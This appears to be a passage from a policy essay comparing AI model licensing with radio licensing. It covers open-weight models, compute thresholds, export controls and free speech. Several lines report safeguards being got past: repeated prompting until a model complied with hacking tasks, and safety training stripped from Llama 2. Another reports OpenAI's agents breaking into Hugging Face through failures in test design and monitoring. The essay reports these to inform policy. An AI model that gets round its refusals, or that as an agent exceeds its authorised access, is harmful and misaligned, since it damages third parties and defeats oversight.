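The European Union also acts after release, but without going to court first. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge its decisions in court afterwards. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks themselves and report serious incidents, but they don't need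 permission to release a model. H.R. 9925, a bill in the US House of Representatives, relies on audits and reports, which give officials information without making developers wait for approval.

| Proposal or law | When the state can first stop a model | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Before development | Development stays paused |
| Salvador | Before training, and again before release | The developer may not train or release |
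| EU AI Act | Once the model is on the market | The model stays on the market |
| Anthropic's draft | When a judge finds an imminent risk | The model stays in use |

When an agency has few experts and many applications, it matters a great deal whether a product can be sold if officials do nothing. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug, after which the company could sell it. That limited delays but left patients exposed if reviewers were slow. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. Each finding restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress lengthened the period to 180 days, gave the FDA power over clinical trials, and barred companies from selling a new drug until the agency approved it.

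An AI law could use a deadline in the same way, automatically approving models close to ones already in use once the deadline passed, but requiring explicit approval for any model that goes well beyond them. Officials would still have to tell the two groups apart, and they would need reviewers who know enough to notice, as Kelsey did, when an application leaves out something important.

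## Can a refusal be enforced? Pirate stations and copied models

Refusing a licence protects nobody if the applicant can go ahead anyway. Economists call a thing excludable if it is practical to stop people from using it without permission. A theatre seat is excludable, but a lighthouse beam is not, because the keeper cannot hide it from ships that have not paid. Nothing physical stops people from transmitting on someone else's radio channel, so a channel is excludable only because the state can find intruders and shut them down. The weights of an AI model are easy to guard while the developer has the only copy, but almost impossible to guard once other people have copies.

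### An attic in Brooklyn

A radio station cannot reach a large audience and stay hidden, because inspectors can trace its signal to the transmitter. In his essay for Brookings, Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, described vehicles with direction-finding equipment that patrol for unlicensed, or pirate, stations. One pirate station that the FCC closed while he was chairman consisted of an ordinary laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement. In early 2024 the agency closed five pirate stations in Florida within a few weeks.

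Transmitters are cheap, so a pirate who loses one can start again in another building. In 2020 Congress raised the maximum fine to $2 million and allowed the FCC to fine landlords who knowingly let pirates use their property. Pirates still appear, but they do not defeat the licensing system, because a small station spoils reception only in its own neighbourhood and only while it is on the air. The FCC can therefore act late, and miss some pirates altogether, without lasting damage to licensed stations.

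Wheeler thought that open models made "pirate AI" possible in the same way. He expected them to be weaker than the big companies' models, as a pirate station is weaker than a licensed one, but good enough for many purposes, free, and easy to modify. He cited a leaked Google document according to which experiments that once took a major research organisation now needed "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". He concluded that open models would leave a huge hole in any licensing scheme. Pirate AI is probably harder to police than pirate radio, because the FCC can trace a station by its signal, and a copied model running on a private computer doesn't broadcast one.

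### Nothing to follow, nothing to switch off

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them on a computer with no internet connection. According to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, this is one of the main attractions of open-weight models, because a business can use them without sending confidential data to anyone else. Criminals get the same privacy, and even when other people see the output, such as a fraudulent email or malicious code, it does not reliably show which model produced it.

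A person running a downloaded model is therefore more like somebody listening to the radio at home than a pirate broadcaster. Governments that wanted to stop their citizens from hearing foreign stations had to jam the signal or search houses, but a downloaded model has no signal to jam.

The size of the largest models offers some protection, because running one takes a server with several expensive chips, which few individuals own. But thousands of businesses have such servers, and one running a forbidden model looks much like any other. Smaller models also catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best performance of a given time within a year.

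There is also no equivalent of closing the transmitter, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can sometimes get past a model's refusals without retraining it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gives an example in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

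### Training, release and use

A state could require a licence to train a model, to release it, or to use it. The state can prevent less at each stage than at the one before.

Refusing permission to train is the most secure option. A large training run is hard to hide, and if it never happens, there are no weights to copy or steal. But officials know least about what they are refusing at this stage, because there is no model to test.

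Officials have the best combination of knowledge and control between training and release, when they can have a finished model tested and still stop it from spreading. This depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is a one-terabyte file, which a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy in about 13 minutes. A licence to release would therefore need security conditions that begin during training. It would also have to cover limited releases like the one from which LLaMA leaked in 2023.

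An agency that approves a closed release and later regrets it can order the company to switch the model off, but it cannot undo an open-weight release. An agency could therefore let a company offer a model provisionally through the company's own servers, but it would have only one chance to decide about publishing the weights.

After a closed model is released, the state can still act through the company that runs it. With open weights, it can reach only users who run the model on somebody else's computers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can run such models for customers. These hosts have to advertise, so officials can find them as easily as a radio station, and could order them to drop a model. This would stop casual users but not anyone who already had a copy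 and a server. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly concludes that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

### How long a refusal would hold

A government's refusal to let a company publish a model works until someone else publishes an equally capable one. The best evidence on how long that takes is the lag between closed models and the open-weight models that match them.

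In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by four months on average. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of recalculations from randomly resampled results. Under a stricter test, which required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5, which was eight months older, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older.

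AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that normally require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older.

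| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated 32-step attack | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2), more than 7 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined score on hacking | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) |

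The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI warned that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of public and private tests, found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, and thought it had slightly underestimated them.

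The trend is also unclear. By AISI's tests, open models were catching up in hacking, where it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But on Epoch AI's general index, the lag grew from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026.

A lag of a few months can accompany a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with AISI's result, because GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February, and two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April. AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier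 US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model yet at hacking but still far behind the American leaders, and that its safeguards did not block any of the offensive work.

These lags also reflect conditions without refusals, in which developers can study one another's released models and even train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers (distillation). If a government refused a closed release as well, competitors would have nothing to imitate and might take longer to catch up, though a theft of the model would eliminate the delay.

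### Developers abroad

Most of the models that determine the lag are Chinese, and an American licence would not bind the companies that make them. Radio regulators had the same problem. In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas broadcaster who prescribed medicines to listeners over the air. He built a more powerful station just across the border in Mexico and kept broadcasting to American homes for most of the decade. In 1934 Congress made it illegal to send programmes from an American studio to such a station without permission, but only Mexico could close the transmitter.

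A foreign model is harder to keep out than a foreign signal because a single release of its weights lets people keep copies. If China stopped its companies from publishing weights next year, people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

China might do so, though its government has not decided. Some observers took President Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech, which called for countries to encourage open source, as a commitment to open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the speech also called for security and controllability, and that China's 2023 rules on generative AI give equal weight to development and security. A government that cares about control has its own reasons to worry about what its citizens might do with a downloaded model. An agreement is therefore conceivable, though each country would also gain if the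 other restricted its companies first.

American policy partly favours openness. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly exclude open-weight ones, according to Cooley. The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, so that users have an alternative to Chinese ones. If the United States refused such releases and China did not, many users would choose Chinese models, which the Manhattan Institute reports are easier to jailbreak.

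### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the best-known argument that AI licensing can't be enforced in June 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they wrote that malicious developers would ignore the requirement. To catch them, governments would have to monitor data centres, and as training became cheaper this would take ever more intrusive surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. They wrote that licensing could "at most, buy a few years of time".

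They also thought it might make AI more dangerous. If only a few companies could build advanced models, thousands of applications would depend on the same ones, and a single security flaw would expose them all. They argued from experience in computer security that it is better to find weaknesses in the open.

If anyone can ignore the law, a licence should not leave the field to a few companies. Both objections can hold only if honest small firms obey while criminals do not. That would be the worst outcome for a licence, but it applies to models that many people can afford to train. The companies at the frontier have offices, thousands of employees and enormous data centres, and could not carry on in secret after a refusal. Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that a licence confined to the most powerful models might be more feasible, though they thought it would still need extraordinary government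 powers unless every capable developer complied.

The objection has held up better for release than for training. A refusal was expected to hold for a few years at most, but the measured lags suggest that an American one would last well under a year if Chinese companies kept publishing.

Their later work is less about whether governments could enforce a licence than about whether governments need such drastic measures. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic intervention. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Institute, they respond to a critic who thinks hacking and biological risks justify restrictions on release. They set out the drawbacks of such restrictions and argue for resilience, which means making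 society better able to withstand misuse.

Resilience deals with copies that a licence cannot reach, including those already in circulation. Its weakness is that it needs funding, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge governments have been reluctant to provide. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports openness where society can manage the risks, and also calls for concrete investment in public readiness.

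### What a few months can buy

The main reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that resilience takes time to build, and a refusal provides some of that time. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities.

Suppose hospitals need eight months to repair the flaws a new model can find, and a foreign company will publish an equally capable model in five months. If the first developer publishes its weights at once, attackers have eight months to exploit the flaws. If an agency refuses publication but lets the hospitals' security staff use the model, attackers have three months. If the agency refuses but the hospitals don't start repairs until the foreign model is published, attackers still have eight months, starting five months later. Most of the benefit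 of a refusal therefore comes from what defenders do during the delay.

Defenders may not be quick enough. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so the fixes revealed the vulnerabilities. A few months' warning would help only organisations that install updates promptly.

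Some defenders rely on the open models that a refusal would take away. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (August 2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points are compatible with a refusal that covers only the newest models, since hospitals could still use older open models and could use the newest ones through their developers.

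When harm cannot be repaired, a delay has value even if nobody uses the time to prepare. If publishing a model would add 1 per cent a year to the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, a five-month delay would avoid about $42 billion in expected harm. During those months, the public would lose only the benefits an open release has over a closed one. For ordinary fraud, where the extra harm is modest and victims can recover, the same delay might not be worth the cost of the agency.

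In every case, the delay depends on the refused model being more capable than any already public. An agency would have to compare the model in each application with the most capable one available for download anywhere in the world. Once an equally capable model is available, refusing another protects hardly anyone and mainly hurts the applicant.

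## Computing power as the nearest thing to spectrum

Inspectors cannot find or switch off a downloaded model, but the chips that trained it filled a large building and used as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes computing power the part of AI that governments can control most easily. If so, officials might license chips or data centres much as they license radio stations.

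### Four properties

The 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, compared compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to a model. They rated compute highly on four properties and rated no other input highly on any of them.

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips close together. In 2024, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. A site that size needs power permits and usually shows up in satellite images. It is also harder to move than a transmitter in an attic, though an owner could put it underground. Radio inspectors found transmitters by following the signal, which led them to the offence itself. But a satellite image shows only a building, and most large data centres also do ordinary business computing, so officials would need the operator to tell them what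 the chips were doing.

Compute is excludable because whoever has a chip decides who may send it instructions. The owner can disconnect a customer, or a hacker once someone notices the intrusion. The equivalent in radio, exclusive use of a frequency, depended entirely on the law.

Compute, like radio frequency and power, can be measured. The Federal Radio Commission could specify kilocycles and watts in a licence because engineers could measure both. Officials can likewise use the number and speed of a cluster's chips to calculate how many operations it can perform in a month.

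The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, has no good parallel in radio, because by 1926 a competent amateur could build a transmitter. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. A government with influence over these companies can control chips before anyone buys them. It could do this without affecting most computing. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022.

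| | Radio station in 1927 | Data centre with AI chips | Copied model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding it | Follow the signal to the transmitter | Look for the building and its power supply | No signal to follow |
| Measuring it | Frequency and power | Number of chips times their speed | File size, which reveals little about ability |
| Keeping others out | By law, with inspectors to enforce it | By cutting off access to the machines | Almost impossible after release |
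| Controlling the supply | Amateurs could build transmitters | A few companies make the chips | Anyone with a copy can make another |

### Scarce, but without interference

Compute is therefore as easy to police as radio, or easier. Whether it gives the same reason for a licence is a different matter.

Chips are rivalrous, since two companies cannot use the same chip at once. But one company's chips don't interfere with another's, so ten companies can all run their own clusters at full speed. Steel and land are rivalrous in the same way, and Coase thought prices could handle that kind of rivalry. When two companies want the same chips, the seller can take the higher offer, and the other company can order more.

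A buyer who loses out on chips can order others, because factories can make more. The 1920s broadcast band had only 96 channels, and no factory could add to them. Chip supply responds slowly, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and ASML's lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But even a shortage that lasts for years can end, so it is a weak reason to have a permanent commission choose among buyers.

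The closest thing to interference is on the electricity grid. A data centre that draws 50 megawatts shares power lines and generators with its neighbours, and it can raise their bills. Each additional data centre can make this worse, even if they all obey the law. Here too, charging can remove the need for an official to decide which data centre deserves the power. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Senate passed a bill, by 62 votes to 33, that would make data centres needing more than 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid. The House had not yet acted on it.

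A government could also ration chips on purpose. Sastry and colleagues describe possible options that include steering compute towards defensive uses, slowing AI progress as a whole, and pooling chips in one international project, though they disagree among themselves about which are desirable. An agency that decided which projects got the chips would be issuing allocation licences. It would have to rank applicants, as the radio commission did, but it would have created the shortage itself.

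### A run of 10^26 FLOP

An example shows what officials would be looking for. Suppose a company wants to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the run achieves 35 per cent of the peak. The number of chips needed is

10^26 / (10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6),

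or about 33,000. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, nearly 1.3 for each chip. Allowing 1.5 kilowatts a chip to cover networking and cooling, the cluster needs about 50 megawatts. At $5.60 an hour for each chip, the rental price that Sastry and colleagues used for a similar calculation, the run would cost about $440 million.

The figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above that size. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25. Biden's order also required reports on any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The cluster in the example reaches a third of that, so a company could have trained a reportable model without having to report the cluster.

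Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after two years a model as capable as the one in the example would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The run would need about 3,700 chips and 5.5 megawatts, and would cost about $50 million. It would be far below the American threshold and just above the European one.

The true rate is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. After two years, the run in the example would need about 10,000 chips and 15 megawatts at the slow end of that range, and about 1,200 chips and less than 2 megawatts at the fast end. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord,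 2025) used a figure of four times a year for the falling cost of training a model like GPT-4, which includes cheaper hardware. These estimates predate the models of 2026. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is some reason to expect a rate towards the fast end.

Efficiency gains don't remove the need for large clusters, because leading developers use the savings to build more capable models. Sastry and colleagues write that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time, while the compute needed for the best current model rises. A licence for large clusters would therefore keep covering the newest models, but within a few years developers could match each generation using clusters too small to need a licence.

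How much this matters depends on the danger. In hacking, a two-year-old ability may be tolerable if defenders have better models and have fixed the flaws it can find. But a level of ability that is enough to help someone make a biological weapon will still be enough two years later. The threshold would then have to fall every year, until it covered clusters that many companies own.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

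Critics of compute thresholds doubt that compute ever measured risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (Hooker, 2024, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that governments had never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or specified which operations to count, so a developer could choose a counting method that kept it under the line. She also noted that some small models outperform much larger ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion, which she attributed to better data and training methods. The number of weights is a poor guide to compute, since a developer can train a small model on more text, but the example does show how much besides size affects performance.

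Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a fixed percentage of new models, and an index that combines several measures of risk. The index is the better part of the proposal. The threshold would keep up with the industry, but it would catch ten of every 200 models regardless of how many were dangerous.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also regards training compute as imperfect, but defends it as one tool among several. It describes "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better methods, as promising. In the example above, the 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP run of two years later would still count as 10^26, because each operation achieves nine times as much. To use this measure, officials would have to know how efficient a developer's methods are, which is among developers' most closely guarded information.

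Since 2024, developers have relied more on compute used after training. A model can produce a better answer by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and picking the best. Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much compute on an answer is equivalent to using about five times as much in training. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual compute on a problem performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. To match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train with 3 × 10^25 and use between five and six times the usual compute on each answer.

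Spending more compute on answers has limits, because many methods stop improving beyond a certain point. It helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but this is also true of much of hacking. Ord found no easy way to fix the threshold. A rule that counted the compute spent on answers would depend on how each customer used the model, whereas the existing rules are meant to identify dangerous models.

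When a model reasons at length and needs enormous amounts of compute for each hard problem, anyone who steals or downloads it also needs the chips to run it. A control on chips would therefore reach some people whom a control on weights cannot. But the work of answering questions can easily spread over many sites, so officials would find it harder to spot than training, which is most efficient in one big building.

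Distillation is another way to stay below a compute threshold. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" model and then uses it to train a "student" nearly as capable with less than 10^25 FLOP. The firm notes that the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators, which could cover the student. A threshold would also cover the teacher, unless it belonged to somebody else or the developer had trained it abroad. Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less compute, typically under 1 per cent of that used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For the 10^26 model, that would be up to 10^24 FLOP, or about 330 chips running for 100 days.

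A developer might also split a training run among several sites. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging their adjustments to the weights, so companies put them in one building with very fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before the sites combine their results, so slower connections are enough. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large model on masses of scattered consumer chips was technically infeasible. Late that year the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents, but that run used less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP. A company with its own data centres could split a run more easily, for example by dividing the 33,000 chips among three sites of 11,000, each drawing about 16.5 megawatts. A rule based on the size of buildings would then miss the run, but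 a register of chip owners would still cover the chips.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as training budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 would exceed 10^26. A threshold can thus cover too many models for the agency's staff to examine and still miss a dangerous distilled model.

### Licensing the data centre

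Microsoft proposed the fullest early scheme for licensing compute. In a May 2023 white paper, it endorsed Altman's call to license highly capable models and proposed also licensing the operators of data centres where companies test or run them. It compared this with how governments regulate telecommunications network operators. Data centre operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and perhaps comply with export controls.

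After that, the operator would have continuing duties, some of them borrowed from banking. Under "know your customer" rules, banks must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. The operator of a licensed data centre would in some cases do the same for people who use a powerful model. It might also report any use of compute large enough to be a major training run, so that the regulator could check whether the customer had a licence to train. Where an AI system controlled something like an electricity grid, the operator would need to be able to intervene if the system's own safeguards failed.

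This is a screening licence, because any operator that met the standards could have one, including a developer with its own data centre. It would make refusals easier to enforce, since a developer that was refused a licence to train would have nowhere to train lawfully. Officials would watch the operators, who would be far fewer than the possible developers. The company that sold the compute would also have records of the customer, the number of chips and the hours used, which outsiders cannot get from a satellite image.

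Microsoft accepted that a compute threshold was imperfect and unlikely to last. It wanted to start with one and move quickly to a threshold based on what models can do. More than three years later, governments still have no reliable way to measure dangerous capabilities.

### Permission to export

The United States already licenses the export of computing power. In October 2022 the government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules after Nvidia designed chips to fall just below the limit. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* describes what followed. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. In May, days before this rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Around the end of that year, Trump allowed Nvidia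 to sell China the H200, an advanced chip but not its best.

Each such sale still needs a licence from the Department of Commerce. Since January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for some of these applications, the department has decided them case by case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the department approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many arrived. If all of them did, and each matched an H100, they would be enough for about 26 simultaneous runs like the one in the example.

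Companies could also avoid the rules by renting. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could train a model on advanced chips in a data centre in Singapore, which could buy them without a licence. On 16 November the government released a new rule meant to close this gap. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, Russia and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. This limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the worldwide requirement of January 2025.

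On 750 H100s, the example's run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12 years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, then after four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 54 days. The limit is therefore strict enough to keep a company from training a frontier model, but not from eventually matching an older one.

An export licence gives the United States some power over people it cannot license, by controlling something they need from America. The 1934 ban on supplying Brinkley's Mexican station from an American studio without permission did the same.

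Enforcing the rule is difficult even though chips are physical objects. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Smugglers send servers through intermediaries in other countries. Nvidia has built software that could show which country a chip is operating in and offers it as an option, but has opposed the Chip Security Act, a proposed law that would make it compulsory. Reuters reported in late November that the proposal might become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass in December.

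These licences depend on who the buyer is and where it has its headquarters. A careful Chinese developer needs permission to buy 100,000 chips that a careless American one could buy without it. That makes sense for a policy meant to preserve an American lead over China, but it does little to make any particular model safe. It also encourages China to build its own supply chain, which would weaken the concentration of supply that makes the control possible.

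### A halt to building

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and one of those laws expressly ended the halt. Among other things, the laws must require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, ensure that AI benefits workers, prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, and allow communities to reject them. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

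The bill defines an AI data centre partly by its physical features. A site counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its equipment with liquid. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one rack would meet the 20-kilowatt test. The example cluster, at 50 megawatts, is over the size threshold, but if efficiency improved threefold a year, a cluster of less than 20 megawatts could train an equally capable model after about ten months. The bill also covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", whatever its size. It does not define "at scale", but the smaller cluster would be covered if a court agreed that it met that description.

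A halt to building is a very indirect way to control training. Companies could keep using the data centres they have, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more already existed in 2023. The halt would slow the growth of compute, and with it AI progress, without anyone having to evaluate individual models. It would also put pressure on Congress to write the approval law that the sponsors want. In their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), they called it a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity".

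Much of the public's support for limits comes from more local concerns. The Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) reports that about six in ten Americans favour limiting the number of new data centres, and that most are very worried about the effect on electricity prices or water supplies. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* reports that New York's governor has announced a one-year moratorium. Like the whistle of 1926, a higher electricity bill is something people notice at home and can link to a likely cause. It could justify licensing data centres as governments license other large building projects. But a data centre that paid for its own power lines and used little water would meet the terms of such a licence whatever model its customers trained there.

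### Where a compute licence helps

The Federal Radio Commission could learn almost everything it needed to know about interference from stations' frequency, power and location, because these cause it. An engineer could use two stations' power and the distance between them to estimate where listeners would hear each one clearly. There is no similar way to calculate the harm a model might do from the number of chips used to train it. Two companies can each train a model with 10^26 FLOP on 33,000 chips, and one may have tested its model thoroughly and protected its weights while the other has done neither. A licence based only on compute would treat them alike.

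OpenAI would almost certainly have qualified for a compute licence in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It was a known company using its chips for a purpose it could have declared. The failures were in the design of a test and the monitoring of the agents, so officials would have had to set conditions on both to make a difference.

Some dangerous models may not need a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of the general one. Sastry and colleagues also describe researchers who used $200 and a single chip to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. A licensing scheme that covered computing on that scale would have to watch universities, small firms and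 hobbyists.

Compute is more useful as a reason to examine a developer than as a reason to refuse it a licence. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary examination if that is all the threshold triggers, but it stops a harmless model if the threshold decides who may train. Officials can therefore set a threshold for examination fairly low and accept that it is imprecise. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on similar grounds. The same reasoning answers part of Hooker's criticism, since an imprecise filter can still save a great deal of work, but not the part about models that never reach the threshold.

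Compute also gives an agency a way to act before training begins. The planned number of chips and operations is one of the few facts it can check at that stage, and if it refuses a licence, it can order the data centre not to proceed. Sastry and colleagues describe more ambitious controls, such as chips that will perform a very large run only if several parties consent, or that cannot connect to more than a certain number of others. Much of this still needs research, and it would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

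All these controls work only if a dangerous model needs more chips than most organisations can get. After four years of threefold annual improvement, a model as capable as the one in the example would take about 400 chips, 0.6 megawatts and $5.5 million. A university could house that cluster, and regulators could no longer rely on a single rule about large data centres to find it.

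## Scarcity, speech and the courts

A court could strike down an agency's licensing power even if the agency knew which data centres to watch. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Judges would almost certainly strike down a law that required newspapers to get a licence, but they have let the government license broadcasters since 1927 because there are too few frequencies. A frontier developer that was refused a licence could afford to sue, and would probably claim that the refusal violated its freedom of speech. Its chances depend on whether the special treatment of radio extends to AI and, if it does not, whether an AI licence could be constitutional without it.

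### More than a traffic officer

By the late 1930s networks such as the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) supplied many local stations with programmes under contract. The FCC thought that some of these contracts left stations too little freedom to serve their own communities. According to the entry *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, the commission could not regulate the networks directly, so it aimed its rules at the stations' licences. A station that signed a contract that broke the rules would lose its licence. NBC sued, arguing that the FCC was only a traffic officer whose job was to stop signals interfering with each other, and that the rules violated freedom of speech.

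In 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Officials could not choose between two qualified applicants for a channel just by preventing interference, so the Court concluded that Congress wanted the FCC to consider the service each would provide. It gave the example of a town with room for two stations, where one qualified man obtains both licences and broadcasts the same programmes on both. This causes no interference but wastes a channel. Comparing broadcasting to traffic, the Court said the FCC therefore had to determine "the composition of that traffic" as well as direct it.

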